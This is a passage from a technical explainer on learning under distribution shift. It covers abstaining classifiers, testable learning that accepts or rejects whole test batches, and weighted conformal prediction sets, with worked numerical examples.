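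Examining a whole batch of test inputs also protects against attacks that no single-input detector can stop. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lowercase letters, found letters it misclassified, and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each. SelectiveNet, an earlier classifier that can abstain, processed the copies one at a time and misclassified most of them. A simplified version of their method, which learns to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, rejected most of the copies because the test batch contained so many similar images.

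If p(y|x) changes, the guarantee fails without any warning. Suppose the threshold in the example moves from 5 to 8 at test time. Rejectron still predicts 1 for inputs between 6 and 8, and all of those predictions are wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a milder case, where some rule in the family has an error of at most η on both the training and test distributions. No learner can then guarantee that the error rate on the test distribution and the abstention rate on the training distribution both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

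### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting classifier in the family, and for many families nobody knows a fast one. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives fast algorithms for some families under a weaker requirement. The learner may reject the whole test batch instead of outputting a classifier for it. Any classifier it outputs must, with high probability, have test error at most ε. If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it must output a classifier with high probability.

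In one of their methods, the true boundary is a line through the origin (or its equivalent in more dimensions) and the training inputs are Gaussian. Suppose the training data fix the angle of the line to within 1 degree. The possible lines then disagree only in two narrow wedges, which contain about 1.1% of the training inputs. The learner counts the test inputs in the wedges. If 1% of them lie there, it accepts, because it can be wrong on at most that 1%. If 20% do, it rejects. It makes no assumption about how the test inputs are distributed, so it can accept a very large shift that avoids the wedges.

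For other families, Klivans and colleagues compare the test inputs with the training distribution on the averages of the inputs, their squares, their products and so on, and reject if any average differs too much. This test can reject harmless shifts, and their definition allows such rejections. Their fast algorithms need training inputs from a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. They prove that for some richer families, any learner meeting their definition takes far longer than an ordinary learner.

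This guarantee also depends on p(y|x). Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner in their framework can guarantee a test error better than a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. λ is 0 if one classifier in the family gives all the training and test labels, but it can be as high as 0.1 if a tenth of the test labels differ from that classifier's. Estimating λ requires test labels, so a user who has a certificate but no test labels has to assume that λ is small.

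### Prediction sets under covariate shift

A classifier can return several labels instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, builds sets of labels that contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, but it assumes that the test data are distributed like the labelled data used for calibration. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to covariate shift by weighting the calibration data.

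Suppose the calibration data are ten labelled photographs, eight clear and two blurred. Each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to its correct label. The clear photographs all score 0.30 or less, and the blurred ones score 0.45 and 0.70. We want 80% coverage. The ordinary method gives each of the ten scores a weight of 1/11 and reserves the last 1/11 for the new photograph, whose score it treats as infinite. The threshold is the score at which the weights, added from the lowest score up, first reach 80%, which here is the ninth score, 0.45.

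The classifier gives a new, blurred photograph probabilities of 0.58 for cat, 0.31 for dog and 0.11 for horse, so the labels' scores are 0.42, 0.69 and 0.89. Only the score for "cat" is below the threshold, so the prediction set is {cat}.

Now suppose 20% of photographs were blurred in the calibration distribution but 50% are in the test distribution. The importance weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for clear photographs and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for blurred ones. The weighted method gives calibration example i the share

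$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

where x is the new input, and reserves the remaining share for the new input itself. The denominator is 8 × 0.625 + 2 × 2.5 + 2.5 = 12.5. The clear photographs make up 40% of the total, the score of 0.45 brings it to 60%, and the score of 0.70 brings it to 80%. The threshold rises to 0.70 and the set becomes {cat, dog}.

If 80% of the test photographs were blurred, the weights would be 0.25 and 4, and the ten calibration scores would make up only 71% of the total weight. No finite threshold would reach the required 80%, so the prediction set would contain every label. It would always include the right one, but it would not help the user narrow down the options.

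Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the weighted sets have at least the chosen coverage if p(y|x) is unchanged, the ratio w is known up to a constant, and the training distribution covers the test inputs. They assume nothing else about the data. The result holds for any classifier, though a bad one gives large sets. The coverage is an average over inputs, so a method with 90% coverage might cover every clear photograph but only 80% of equally common blurred ones.

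Their experiment used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings, with prediction intervals in place of sets of labels. They aimed for 90% coverage and averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data:

| Method and test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, no shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary, covariate shift | 82.2% |
| Weighted with the true ratio, covariate shift | 90.8% |
| Weighted with an estimated ratio, covariate shift | 91.0% |

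Weighting made coverage vary more between splits, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the increase. Estimating the ratio did little harm here, but the data had only five input variables. Even with so few, one of the two estimators would sometimes have produced infinite weights if Tibshirani and colleagues hadn't kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

The theorem averages over calibration samples as well, so a user with one unlucky sample may get lower coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that aiming for a suitably higher coverage gives a guarantee that holds for most individual samples. It also warns against bounds that depend on the largest weight. In its example, the weight is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 everywhere else, so using such a bound amounts to dividing the size of the calibration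 set by about 21. The effective sample size formula gives an actual loss of only about 17%, because few calibration examples have the large weight.

We can bound the loss of coverage from a wrong ratio or a changed p(y|x), because replacing one distribution with another can't change the probability of any event by more than the total variation distance between them. If an analyst's weights correspond to a test distribution with 50% blurred photographs when the true share is 80%, the distance is 0.3, so coverage could fall from 80% to as low as 50%.

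If p(y|x) changes, coverage can fall by as much as the average distance between the old and new label probabilities over the test inputs. When the clinic's disease became twice as common, this average was 0.083, so sets built for 90% coverage might cover only about 82%. An analyst can check the weights against more unlabelled inputs, but needs labels to measure this distance.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also applies the weighting method to label shift, with weights that depend on the label instead of the input. For the clinic where fever rose to 32% of patients, covariate shift implies weights of 1.23 for patients with a fever and 0.92 for those without, while label shift implies 2 for the sick and 0.89 for the healthy. An analyst who knows only the new patients' temperatures can calculate both sets of weights but has no data for choosing between them.
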